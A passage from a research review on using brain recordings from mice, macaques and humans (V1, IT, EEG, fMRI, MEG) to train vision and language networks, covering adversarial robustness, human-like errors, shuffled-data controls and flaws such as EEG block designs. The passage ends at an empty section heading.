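Shuffled data came within 0.4 points of the real recordings in CORnet-Z. The real data had a clearer advantage against attacks that changed the image in a single step, in the direction that most increased the network's loss. But shuffled recordings and random numbers also made the network more robust than ordinary training did, up to moderate attack strengths. Against stronger attacks, the random numbers did better than the recordings. Pirlot and colleagues conclude that the detailed content of the brain's representations gives some protection. Single-step attacks are weak, however, and a stronger method might have reduced or removed the difference.

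### What shuffled recordings can show

Safarani and colleagues found that shuffled recordings did not improve robustness, while Federer's and Pirlot's teams found that shuffled recordings improved accuracy on clean images nearly as much as real ones. These results are less contradictory than they seem, because the measures differ. In Safarani's experiment, accuracy on clean images fell with both real and shuffled responses. When Pirlot and colleagues measured robustness, they too found that real recordings worked better.

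The form of the brain loss also matters. A network trained to predict shuffled spike counts for 100,000 pictures can do no better than predict each neuron's average unless it memorizes the pairings, because nothing in a picture indicates its target. The readout can predict those averages without any useful features from the shared layers. A shuffled similarity table still provides a usable target, because it can push the network to spread pictures apart. This may be why Li and colleagues' shuffled similarities produced part of the benefit in the mouse experiment.

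Even Safarani's shuffled network may have gained some robustness, since corrupting the pictures reduced its accuracy proportionately less than the ordinary network's. Its accuracy was 91 percent of the ordinary network's on clean pictures and 98 percent on corrupted ones.

Federer and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses separately, which destroyed both the relationships between neurons and the responses' connection to the images. Pirlot and colleagues moved whole response patterns from one image to another, which kept the relationships between neurons intact. Most of the accuracy gain remained after both kinds of shuffling, so it probably didn't depend on the relationships between neurons or on the responses' connection to the images.

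Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of shuffling the recordings depended on the loss. They trained CORnet-Z on recordings from V1, V4 and IT together and tested its robustness to image corruptions. With deep CCA, shuffling reduced robustness to all 19 corruptions. With VICReg, which brings the network's and the brain's patterns together while keeping the features varied, shuffling made a significant difference on nine. With InfoNCE, which trains the network to pick out each picture's recording from a batch, shuffling made no difference.

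Deep CCA with the real recordings didn't make the network significantly more robust than ordinary training, and neither did V1 recordings alone. The gap between real and shuffled recordings was large because the shuffled recordings made the network worse, so it isn't evidence that the brain data helped. A comparison with shuffled data shows a benefit only if the real data also beat ordinary training.

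Safarani's network meets that condition, with a score of 1.18 against 1.00 for ordinary training and 0.98 for shuffled responses. This is good evidence that the connection between pictures and responses mattered. But the network that learned from the Oracle also became more robust, and the Oracle's own robustness came from training on corrupted images. A useful control would be to co-train a network on the responses of an ordinary classifier with no special robustness. If that worked as well as the monkey data, any informative second task might give the same benefit.

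### Building V1 into the network

Researchers can also use what they know about V1 to design the network itself. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), Dapello, Marques and colleagues replaced the first block of several image classifiers with a fixed model of V1 and trained the remaining layers on ImageNet as usual. They called the resulting networks VOneNets.

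The V1 model begins with a bank of Gabor filters, each of which detects stripes of a particular width and orientation in one part of the image. Dapello and colleagues chose the filters' properties to match published measurements of monkey neurons. Half of the channels imitate simple cells, which respond only if the light and dark stripes are in the right positions, and half imitate complex cells, which are less sensitive to position. The model then adds random noise to each unit, with a variance equal to the unit's activity, because the responses of real neurons vary in roughly this way.

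The V1 model raised ResNet50's accuracy under gradient-based attacks from 16.4 to 51.1 percent, almost as high as an adversarially trained network's. Accuracy on common corruptions rose only from 38.8 to 40.0 percent, and accuracy on clean images fell from 75.6 to 71.7 percent. As in Safarani's experiment, the gains on corruptions were for noise, blur and digital effects.

This approach lets researchers remove parts of the V1 model one at a time. Removing the noise lowered accuracy under attack by 30.6 points, although the model still predicted real V1 responses about as well as before. But adding only the noise to an ordinary ResNet50 produced less than half of the overall improvement on attacked and corrupted images.

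This complicates the observation that led Dapello and colleagues to build VOneNets. Among 30 existing networks, those that predicted V1 better were also more accurate under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. But the three adversarially trained networks in the group predicted V1 best, without training on any V1 data. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* also links robustness to a closer match with V1. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because robust networks become more like V1, instead of the other way round.

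Matching the filters to real neurons seems to matter more for corruptions than for attacks. When Dapello and colleagues sampled the filters' properties evenly from a biological range, instead of in the proportions found in monkeys, accuracy on corrupted images dropped by 1.1 points, nearly the whole gain, but accuracy under attack didn't fall. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023), a follow-up that tested VOneNets on corrupted Tiny ImageNet pictures, concluded that the match to V1 was essential.

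## Matching macaque inferior temporal cortex and the effect on human-like errors

V1 responds mainly to edges and stripes, so matching it constrains a network's early layers and leaves the classification task to shape the later ones. IT is near the other end of the visual pathway, and its activity is more closely tied to what an animal recognizes. Earlier research showed that a linear readout of IT neurons predicts how well primates recognize objects. A network with a more IT-like late layer might therefore make mistakes on the same images as people and be harder to fool. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), some of whom had earlier built the VOneNets, tested both ideas in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*.

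### Fine-tuning on recordings from six monkeys

The recordings came from six macaques with electrode arrays implanted in IT. The training images were computer-generated and showed single objects from ten categories, including bears, elephants and faces.

Dapello and colleagues started with a version of CORnet-S already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. CORnet-S is a deeper relative of CORnet-Z that passes a picture through some of its layers several times. They continued its training with a classification loss and a second loss based on CKA, which compared the network's IT stage with the monkeys' IT. CKA gives a single score for the whole similarity table, whereas Li and colleagues' mouse penalty compared one pair of images at a time. Both losses adjusted every layer that fed into the IT stage, and the classification loss kept the network from losing its ability to recognize objects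 as the match improved.

An electrode array samples only a small part of IT, so a network could come to resemble the recorded sites in one monkey without becoming more like IT in general. To rule this out, Dapello and colleagues measured the network's similarity to IT in animals whose recordings they had not used for training, and on two sets of images with different statistics.

They trained many networks under different conditions so that the networks would vary widely in their similarity to IT. As controls, they trained some networks to match random targets and others to match recordings assigned to the wrong images.

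### Scoring errors image by image

Two observers can be equally accurate but find different images difficult. In 2018, Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues developed a way to compare which images people, monkeys and networks find difficult, based on more than a million trials from 1,472 people and five macaques. In each trial, the person or monkey briefly saw an image and then chose which of two objects was in it.

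For each image and each wrong alternative, the measure starts with two proportions. H is how often people chose correctly when they saw this image. F is how often they wrongly chose this image's object when they saw pictures of the alternative. The score is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose the image shows a bear and the alternative is an elephant. If H is 0.84 and F is 0.16, then d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. The next step is to subtract the average d′ for all bear pictures with the same alternative. If that average is 2.5, this picture scores −0.5, so it is harder than most pictures of bears. The subtraction removes the general difficulty of telling bears from elephants and leaves only what is particular to the image.

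Researchers calculate the same scores for a network by fitting a simple classifier to one of its late layers. They then correlate the network's scores with people's and correct for noise:

agreement = r(network, people) / √[r(network, network) × r(people, people)]

Here r(people, people) is the correlation between scores from two halves of the human trials. If it is 0.64 and the network's scores are perfectly repeatable, even an ideal network could reach a raw correlation of only 0.8. A raw correlation of 0.4 then counts as an agreement of 0.5.

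A correlation ignores the overall error rate, so a network that makes far more errors than people can still score well if the same images are relatively difficult for it. Error consistency is a different measure, and a network that does well on one may do badly on the other.

Dapello (2022) noted in a doctoral dissertation, *Towards an Artificial Visual System More Like the Primate Visual System*, that even the convolutional networks that best modelled primate vision did not match people's image-by-image errors well.

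### Gains and their limits

Across the training conditions, the more similar a network was to IT, the better its pattern of easy and difficult images matched people's, and the more robust it was to adversarial attacks. These improvements carried over to images with different statistics from those in the training set.

Making a network robust doesn't necessarily make its errors human-like, so it's notable that both improved. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) cites studies in which robust networks still differed from people in error consistency, and others suggesting that adversarially trained networks may not use the features people use unless researchers train them to. Adversarial training is therefore a strong alternative to training on brain data for robustness, but a weaker one for human-like errors.

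However, neither improvement extended to object categories that were missing from the IT recordings used for training.

The small number of categories may explain this. When the pictures come from ten categories, much of the structure in a similarity table is the difference between same-category and different-category pairs. A network can raise its CKA score by grouping and separating those ten categories as IT does, without much change in how it represents other objects. This may be less of a problem with V1 recordings, because edges and stripes occur in pictures of every kind of object.

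If this explanation is right, recordings for many more categories should extend the benefit. But the network may instead learn only facts about particular objects, and no general bias that would help with new ones. That would undermine much of the original reason for training on brain recordings. Dapello and colleagues call for larger neural datasets.

### Other recordings, networks and image styles

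*Bridging Artificial and Primate Vision*, a master's thesis by Djambazovska (2023), also used large sets of IT recordings to adjust the late layers of a network. The network became more similar to IT in new recording sessions and in monkeys left out of training, and more robust to image distortions and attacks. This supports the other 2023 result, but the thesis isn't fully independent of it, since Kar supervised part of the work and supplied some of the neural data.

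Jain and colleagues had less success with corrupted images. When they used deep CCA to align CORnet-Z with IT alone, it became significantly more robust to only two of the 19 corruptions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Aligning V1, V4 and IT together with VICReg helped with four others: lowered contrast, altered colour saturation, fog and frost. V1 data had not helped with fog or lowered contrast in Safarani and colleagues' study, so the later brain areas may contribute something that V1 does not. VICReg also did significantly better with real recordings than with shuffled ones for contrast, fog and frost.

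Jain and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results were weaker than those of the 2023 study. CORnet-S is much deeper than CORnet-Z and had already learned a richer set of features from ImageNet. The 2023 study also used CKA and a narrower set of pictures, which may have produced more consistent responses and so a stronger training signal. If the narrower set did help, it could explain both why the gains were larger and why they didn't extend to new categories. The two studies also tested different kinds of robustness, and resistance to fog or compression doesn't imply resistance to attacks.

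A network can also fail when the style of a picture changes, whereas people easily recognize a dog in a cartoon or an outline drawing. In *Inferotemporal Cortex Underlies Primate Generalization Capabilities and Brain-Aligned Models Generalize Better*, I Gusti Bagus, Bocini and colleagues (2024) asked whether IT already represents objects in a way that allows recognition across styles, or whether a later part of the brain has to process them further. They recorded from IT in two macaques that saw ten kinds of object in 13 styles, including paintings, sketches, silhouettes and photographs. They fitted a linear readout to the responses to one style, computer-generated naturalistic images, and used it unchanged on the other 12.

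The readout could classify objects in the new styles. I Gusti Bagus and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in its accuracy that about 800 recording sites and 1,000 training images would be enough to match people. They left out styles for which the extrapolation had overestimated the accuracy they could measure. Still, the result suggests that IT contains much of what a network would need to handle unfamiliar styles.

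They then fine-tuned CORnet-S with the ImageNet and CKA losses. As its similarity to IT increased, so did its accuracy on new styles, with a correlation of 0.67. Continuing with the ImageNet loss alone changed neither. Both quantities came from the same training process, so they could have risen together for a reason other than the content of the recordings. For example, only the IT-aligned network trained on the pictures the monkeys had seen, and the pictures alone may have helped. A control with the same pictures and shuffled recordings would test this.

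The improvement may also be small in practical terms. Among 155 existing networks, similarity to IT and accuracy on new styles correlated at 0.46. The curve that I Gusti Bagus and colleagues fitted to those networks gives an accuracy of about 52 percent at an IT similarity of 0.1 and 60 percent at 0.6. Each test offered two choices, so guessing would give 50 percent.

### Attacking the monkey's neurons

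All of these experiments assume that IT is a robust system worth copying. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption with adversarial attacks on IT itself. Dapello and DiCarlo worked on both this study and the 2023 one.

An attacker normally uses a network's weights to find the image change that will have the greatest effect. Nobody has the equivalent information for a monkey's brain, so Guo and colleagues used a model that predicts neurons' responses. They added a readout for 21 recording sites in IT to an adversarially trained ResNet50, then searched for small changes to photographs that would strongly affect each site's predicted response. Each day, they showed the monkey the original and altered photographs, used its responses to improve the model, and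 designed new attacks for the next day. The attacks became much more effective over six days, and for the smallest image changes, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

For site i and photograph x, they defined sensitivity as the largest change in response that an alteration δ of limited size could cause:

sᵢ(x, ε) = max |rᵢ(x) − rᵢ(x + δ)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

They averaged this over photographs and divided it by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. A value of 1 means an attack typically shifts the response by as much as it normally varies from photograph to photograph. The same calculation works for a unit in an artificial network, whose activity has no natural scale.

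Two responses to the same picture usually differ a little, so noise could have made the monkey's neurons look more sensitive than they were. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by counting a change as negative if it went in the opposite direction to the one the previous day's model had predicted. Changes due only to noise would then tend to cancel out.

IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet50, but units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison also favoured IT, because the attacks on it relied on an imperfect model, while those on the networks used their exact weights and kept the best of 100 attempts. Better attacks on IT could only increase its measured sensitivity.

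Even changes of size 1 affected the monkey's neurons. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of 1.73. People who tried to detect changes of size 1 were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a change of size 2.5 to a dog picture made it respond as strongly as it did to its preferred category. Across 17 sites, this took an average change of 4.0. With changes of size 10, the average response rose to 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for the preferred categories.

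Guo and colleagues found this paradoxical, because primate vision seems robust even though its neurons are so sensitive. They suggested that primates might be easier to fool than anyone had thought, or that some mechanism might correct the errors across the population of IT neurons or in a later brain area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is a paradox only if a few IT neurons are enough to identify an object's category. If the category depends on the pattern across many neurons, changing one neuron's response needn't change what the monkey sees. They also pointed out that robust individual neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system. They assumed that the altered pictures had not fooled the monkey, but Guo and colleagues did not test this.

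A population of neurons could be more robust than its members. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal about an object's category, but each is most sensitive to a different, unrelated change to the picture. An attack of a fixed size that targets one neuron can shift its response by s. The best attack of that size on the average of all 100 can shift the average by only s/√100, or a tenth as much, because the attack has to be spread over 100 directions. Averaging leaves the category signal unchanged. If the neurons were all sensitive to the same change, averaging would give no protection. Guo and colleagues attacked sites one at a time, so their results don't show which case applies to IT.

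CKA compares patterns across the whole layer, so an aligned network could gain an arrangement that makes the population robust even if the individual neurons are sensitive. But Lonnqvist and colleagues note that recordings from a small population may miss much of this arrangement. They call for larger recordings and more tests that compare networks with behaviour.

The objection is compatible with the gains in the 2023 study. CORnet-S had no adversarial training, and IT neurons are much less sensitive than units in an ordinary network, so making it more like IT could still help. But Guo and colleagues' result casts doubt on whether copying the sensitivity of single IT neurons could improve a network that already has adversarial training.

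They also found that adversarial training makes networks more like IT. Of the starting points they compared for their neuron model, a late layer of an adversarially trained ResNet50 did best on CKA, on a linear readout and on how well attacks on it transferred to real neurons. As with V1, some of the association between robustness and brain alignment arises because adversarial training makes networks more brain-like without any brain data.

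### Larger networks and larger recordings

Ordinary training can also make a network's errors more human-like. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks on different amounts of labelled data, without any brain recordings. They measured how well each network predicted recordings from V1, V2, V4 and IT, and how well it matched image-level behaviour on 240 of Rajalingham and colleagues' images. On both scales, 1 is the highest score that noise in the data allows. The results followed two curves:

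behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

brain alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. According to the first curve, enough computation would produce a perfect match with behaviour. The second curve levels off at 0.48, less than half of what a perfect model would score. Convolutional networks started with better brain alignment than transformers, the architecture also used in language models, but all the architectures ended up at similar levels.

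The behavioural curve rises so slowly that halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 (2^(1/0.06)) times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf also warn that the curves may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. Even so, the networks' behaviour kept getting closer to that of primates after their brain alignment had nearly stopped improving. Raising IT similarity may have helped CORnet-S make more human-like errors, but other networks can improve in this way without a corresponding increase in brain alignment. Researchers who care mainly about behaviour can also train directly on human judgments, such as which pictures look alike.

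Gokce and Schrimpf suggested co-training on brain data as one way past the plateau. A follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), tested this with much larger datasets. One of these, the THINGS ventral stream spiking dataset, contains recordings from macaque V1, V4 and IT for 22,248 photographs. An older set of V4 and IT recordings that many studies have used, including Jain and colleagues', covers 3,200 images.

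The researchers first fitted linear readouts from a pretrained vision transformer to the neural recordings, then froze the readouts and adjusted the network itself. In ordinary co-training, a readout can improve its predictions while the network's features stay much the same. With the readouts frozen, any improvement has to come from the features. Training alternated between neural data and ImageNet photographs, so the network was still trained to classify images.

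Fine-tuning on the monkey data moderately improved brain alignment, and the benefit carried over to other datasets, including human brain recordings. Alignment rose as Gokce and colleagues added more neural data, with no clear sign of levelling off. Recordings from later visual areas improved alignment more than those from earlier areas, which supports the choice of IT as a target.

These are gains in brain alignment, and the earlier scaling results show that brain alignment and human-like behaviour don't always improve together. But the THINGS photographs cover 1,854 kinds of object, compared with ten in the 2023 training set, so researchers could use them to test why the earlier gains stopped at the trained categories. They could fine-tune a network on recordings for most of the objects, then use the rest to measure its errors and its resistance to attacks.

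## Human EEG and fMRI as training signals for vision networks

Human brains are the obvious ones to record if the aim is for networks to see as people do. Volunteers don't need surgery, and EEG is cheap enough that researchers can collect responses to thousands of colour photographs. But the signals are much cruder. EEG can't pick out single neurons, and *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* (2026) notes that it captures activity deep in the brain poorly. This makes it less suited to studying object recognition, because much of the human counterpart of IT lies on the underside of the brain, away from the electrodes. fMRI reaches those areas, but it is too slow to separate the first response to a picture from later feedback.

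### Weighting photographs by the brain's response

*Using human brain activity to guide machine learning* (Fong, Scheirer and Cox, 2017; journal version 2018) is an early attempt that predates the mouse experiment. The researchers trained a support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two classes. They used fMRI recordings of one person looking at 1,386 photographs of natural scenes to decide how much each training photograph should count. They did not try to make a network's features more brain-like.

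Suppose the task is to tell whether a photograph shows people. Fong and colleagues first trained a separate classifier to do this from activity in seven higher visual areas. They took its confidence c, between 0 and 1, as a measure of how easily the brain recognized the people in the picture. The image classifier then minimized

loss = max(0, (1 − z)(1 + c))

where z is positive if the classifier is right and grows with the photograph's distance from the boundary. A photograph with z = 0.2 costs 0.88 if c is 0.1, but 1.52 if c is 0.9. Training therefore tries hardest to get the brain's easy cases right. Once trained, the classifier needs only the picture.

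Accuracy improved significantly for all four categories tested (people, animals, buildings and food). The gain was large when the classifier used hand-designed edge features and smaller when it used features from a pretrained convolutional network, which may already contain some of the information in the brain data. The gain also depended on the brain area. Data from an area that responds to bodies helped with people and animals, and data from an area that responds to places helped with buildings and food.

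Fong and colleagues did not test shuffled weights. Because c estimates the probability that the category is present, it tends to be higher for pictures that belong to the category. Weights from a brain area that detects bodies well will therefore be high for most pictures of people, and counting those pictures more might by itself change accuracy. Shuffling the weights among the pictures of people would separate this effect from any effect of which pictures were easy for the brain area to classify.

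### The block-design flaw

At about the same time, Spampinato and colleagues reported a more ambitious result with EEG. They showed six people 2,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes, for half a second each. A network trained to identify the class from the EEG was right on 82.9 percent of test trials, compared with 2.5 percent for guessing. They then trained a vision model to produce the same EEG features from photographs, and presented it as a classifier that had acquired human visual abilities.

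The problem was that all 50 pictures of a class appeared one after another in a single block. EEG signals drift slowly for reasons unrelated to the pictures, such as changes in alertness or in the contact between electrode and skin, so trials from the same block resemble each other. Spampinato and colleagues put trials from every block in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore recognize the block from its drift and name the class without using any response to the picture.

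Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018; not the team behind the mouse experiment) showed in *Training on the test set?* that this was happening. On the original data, a single millisecond of EEG from a random moment in the trial still gave about 93 percent accuracy. Filtering out the slow components reduced accuracy from roughly 93 to 32 percent. They also made new recordings with the classes randomly intermixed, and accuracy fell to chance. It rose far above chance again when they relabelled these trials by block, so that each label covered pictures of many different classes.

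Their last test matters most for training networks on brain data. They replaced the EEG features with a random code for each class, and the resulting image classifier did as well or better. If drift gives every class an arbitrary signature, learning to predict that signature amounts to learning the class labels.

A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), disputes the size of the effect. It argues that these correlations last for seconds rather than minutes, and that showing intermixed pictures in rapid succession suppresses the brain signals a classifier needs. In its version of the relabelling test, drift inflated accuracy by less than 10 percent, compared with about 50 percent in the earlier test.

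But if block designs mainly make a real signal easier to detect, a large enough experiment with intermixed classes should detect it too. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials* (2020), Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, who include several of the original critics, ran 1,000 trials for each of 40 classes on one person, in random order. Their accuracy was statistically above chance, but only marginally, which makes the 82.9 percent reported from a far smaller dataset very hard to believe.

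The safe design is to intermix the classes and keep trials recorded close together in the same set, either training or test. *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), a benchmark for decoding pictures from EEG, uses the first 30 pictures of each category for training and the last 20 for testing. This keeps most neighbouring trials in the same set, but if a category's pictures appear consecutively, its training and test trials still come from the same block.

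### Co-training on EEG

Drift is less of a danger when the final test involves no EEG. In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) trained networks on EEG but tested them on adversarially attacked photographs without it. (This is a different Guo from the one who led the attacks on monkey neurons.) They used public recordings from ten people who had each seen 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object, four times per photograph. They averaged the four responses and kept 17 electrodes over the back of the head. Each electrode contributed 100 time points, from 200 milliseconds before the photograph appeared to 800 after, so the training target for each photograph was 1,700 numbers.

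Guo and colleagues started with a ResNet50 already trained on ImageNet. It learned to name the 1,654 kinds of object while a second branch predicted the EEG. Training adjusted the balance between the two tasks, much as in Safarani and colleagues' monkey experiment. Guo and colleagues tried 24 designs, which differed in the type of EEG branch and in which of ResNet50's four blocks of layers fed into it. They trained each design separately on each person's data, from three random starting points, for a total of 720 networks.

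They attacked 1,654 held-out photographs with two versions of projected gradient descent and with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The gain is the network's accuracy under attack minus that of a ResNet50 trained only to classify. The table shows how much the gain varied across the 24 designs, after averaging over people, starting points and the stronger attack sizes.

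| Attack | Smallest gain (points) | Median gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent, L2 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 8.0 |
| Projected gradient descent, L∞ | 1.1 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 7.6 |

Guo and colleagues call the gains consistent because they appeared across designs and starting points, and limited because they were small. The researchers acknowledge that other defences do better. They describe their attacks as strong, but this is debatable. The largest L2 change in the gradient-descent attack was 1, which is smaller than the change from turning a single pixel from black to white. Most of the L∞ limits they averaged over were smaller than one step on the usual 256-level brightness scale.

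Designs that predicted the EEG better also tended to be more robust, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The relationship was strongest for EEG from 90 to 140 milliseconds after the picture appeared, around when EEG responses to different pictures are easiest to tell apart. Guo and colleagues chose the length of this window because it gave the highest correlation, so the figures are probably somewhat inflated. The designs also differ in how directly the EEG branch can change the layers used for classification, which could affect both prediction and robustness. A transformer branch fed by the third block had the highest EEG prediction score, 0.309, but gained only 5.3 points against the L2 gradient attack, compared with 8.0 for a simpler branch that combined the third and fourth blocks and scored 0.296.

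The networks best predicted the electrodes at the very back of the head, over early visual cortex. But robustness was more closely related to how well they predicted five electrodes slightly further forward, in the parieto-occipital region. Guo and colleagues suggest that later stages of visual processing contribute more to robustness. EEG is only weak evidence for this because it locates activity poorly.

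Shuffled EEG and random numbers also made networks more robust. Real EEG improved robustness most, but Guo and colleagues show this comparison for the design that had gained most from real EEG, which biases it in favour of the real data. They say that the benefit of the controls deserves separate study.

### Brain alignment without a clear change in behaviour

In *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment* (2024), Lu, Wang and Golomb used the same recordings to try to make networks resemble the human brain more closely, whether or not they resisted attacks. They started with CORnet-S, the network used in the IT experiments, and trained ten copies called ReAlnets, each on one person's EEG. Each copy used all four of its stages to predict the first 200 milliseconds of the EEG response. One part of the loss penalized errors in the predicted EEG. Another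 rewarded predictions that correlated more with the response to the same picture than with responses to other pictures.

The ReAlnets became more similar to EEG responses to 200 photographs of objects not used in training. At peak similarity, the correlation rose by at most about 0.06, up to 40 percent of its original value. The networks also generally became more similar to fMRI recordings from three other people viewing different pictures. A network that had only memorized quirks of one person's EEG would not improve in this way.

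In control experiments, Lu and colleagues paired pictures with the wrong EEG or scrambled the signal in time. The networks' similarity to EEG did not improve significantly, and their similarity to fMRI fell. Guo and colleagues, however, found that shuffled EEG still made networks more robust. The content of the recordings seems essential for raising brain alignment but less important for the small gains in robustness.

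The effect on behaviour was fragile. ReAlnets matched human performance better on the average of two tests, mainly because they improved on the one that compares errors image by image. But only one of the four weights Lu and colleagues tried for the EEG loss produced a significant improvement. A single network trained on all ten people's EEG became more similar to the brain but matched behaviour slightly worse than the original CORnet-S. With ResNet18, the average improvement in matching behaviour wasn't significant.

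### Guidance from successive visual areas

With fMRI, researchers can compare which parts of the visual system provide the most useful training signals. *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (Shao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared V1, V2, V4 and four later areas. The recordings came from the Natural Scenes Dataset, which was made with an unusually powerful 7-tesla scanner. The main analysis used data from one person who had seen 9,841 photographs, most of them three times.

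For each brain area, they trained a ResNet18 to predict the fMRI response to a photograph. They then froze this predictor and used its outputs to guide a second ResNet18 as it learned to classify pictures from 50 ImageNet categories. They applied the brain target near the end of the second network, whichever area it came from.

All seven guided networks resisted attacks better than the controls, and guidance from later areas generally helped more. V1 and V2 gave similar benefits, V4 gave more, and the temporal-occipital area (TO) gave the most. The order was the same under five kinds of attack, including AutoAttack, a demanding combination of several methods. It also held when the team reused the networks' features to write captions. The benefit was smaller on the tiny pictures in CIFAR-100. Recordings from three other people produced a similar progression.

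Shao and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on clean pictures. This ratio can favor a network with lower clean accuracy. A network that falls from 60 to 36 percent scores 0.6, while one that falls from 80 to 40 percent scores 0.5, even though the second is more accurate under attack.

The shuffled control networks were trained with the predictor's response to a different, randomly chosen picture, and they were about as vulnerable as an ordinary network. Guo and colleagues' shuffled EEG may have had more effect because a network can memorize a fixed set of wrong pairings, but not pairings that change at every step.

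The predictors' own biases could also have contributed, as in the mouse experiment, but they can't easily explain why some areas helped more than others, because all seven predictors had the same basic design. Differences in data quality might explain it. TO had the cleanest recordings and the most accurate predictor, and Shao and colleagues say they can't tell whether this or the area's function made it the most helpful. It is also surprising that TO helped most, because neuroscientists know it mainly for its response to motion, though it may also help to process three-dimensional shape.

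Networks guided by later areas also relied more on shape, as people do. Given a picture with the shape of a llama and the texture of broccoli, they chose "llama" more often than ordinary networks, which usually answered "broccoli". Shao and colleagues compared the guided networks with networks trained with stronger weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that also makes a network's output change more smoothly. At similar smoothness, the guided networks relied more on shape and better resisted attacks designed for an ordinary network, so smoothing alone doesn't explain the whole effect.

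### Work since 2024

A 2025 revision of the fMRI study, *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, offers a geometric explanation. Pictures from one category, such as dogs, produce a cloud of activity patterns in a brain area. In later areas, these clouds are more compact and easier to separate from one another with a flat boundary. The guided networks inherited both properties, and how strongly they did so predicted how much robustness they gained. Guidance from this category structure alone qualitatively reproduced the progression across areas, so a network may need only a fairly coarse description of how the brain arranges categories.

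The 2026 follow-up fits this account, since it found that a shift toward low spatial frequencies could not explain the gains. Shao and colleagues also compared the frequency-trained networks with human fMRI. Most were hardly more similar to the brain than ordinary networks, even when they favoured the same frequencies as the guided networks.

These follow-ups explain the robustness gains but do not increase them. Other recent work focuses on brain alignment. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* (Lu and Wang, 2025) trained CORnet-S on fMRI from three people who had viewed 1,200 images. The trained networks were more similar to the brain than the original CORnet-S and a control, including when tested on other people and on EEG.

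The networks in these experiments are also small and old by current standards. *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?* found that large vision-language models, which process both pictures and text, matched EEG without any training on brain data, and did so better than vision-only models. The models that matched best also tended to do better on standard benchmarks. The gains from training a ResNet or CORnet-S on brain data may therefore shrink in a stronger model, as Fong and colleagues' gains did when they replaced hand-designed features with learned ones.

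## Tuning language and speech models on fMRI and MEG

Most of the vision experiments tested whether brain data make a network harder to fool, while language experiments have usually tested whether a model that predicts brain activity better also handles language better. Researchers already knew that models trained only on text can partly predict the brain activity of people reading the same words. Schwartz, Toneva and Wehbe (2019) then trained such a model on brain recordings in *Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models*.

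### BERT and a chapter of Harry Potter

Schwartz and colleagues used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 and trained mainly to guess hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. The brain recordings came from people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* on a screen, one word every half second. Nine people read the 5,176 words in an fMRI scanner, and there were usable MEG recordings from eight readers.

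MEG is fast enough to measure the brain's response to single words. From its representation of each noun, verb or other content word, BERT predicted 6,120 numbers, one for each of 306 sensors at 20 time points. fMRI is too slow for this, because the blood response peaks five to eight seconds after neurons fire. For fMRI, BERT therefore received the 20 words read in the ten seconds before each brain image and predicted the image from one summary representation of the passage.

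For each voxel, Schwartz and colleagues took 20 brain images from a part of the chapter held out of training and checked whether BERT's predictions were closer to the voxel's activity in those images than to its activity in 20 others. Guessing would be right half the time. Fine-tuning all of BERT's weights on the recordings gave better results than training only a linear readout on a frozen BERT, especially in the brain's language areas.

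They then tested whether the change carried over to other people. They tuned BERT on data from the reader whose brain activity was easiest to predict, froze it, and fitted new readouts for the other readers. These readouts were more accurate than ones fitted to the original BERT, so the tuning had captured something the readers' brains had in common.

Transfer between types of recording was less consistent. Tuning BERT on MEG before fMRI slightly improved the fMRI predictions for some readers but left them unchanged or made them worse for others. Still, many readers showed gains in language areas. A single model tuned on all the fMRI and MEG data beat the original BERT but not the models tuned on one person's data.

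Schwartz and colleagues also ran two of the tuned models on GLUE, a collection of English language tests. Most scores changed by less than a point. The largest gain was on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the original BERT scored 61.0 percent, the model tuned first on MEG 65.4, and the joint model 62.0. Both tuned models did slightly worse at rating how similar two sentences are.

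They concluded that the tuning did no harm and may or may not have helped. That caution seems right. The sentence test has only 277 questions in the set they used, so the largest gain amounts to about 12 more correct answers. They also took the original BERT's scores from a published table and did not compare their results with a model tuned on shuffled recordings.

### Speech models and 6.4 hours of stories

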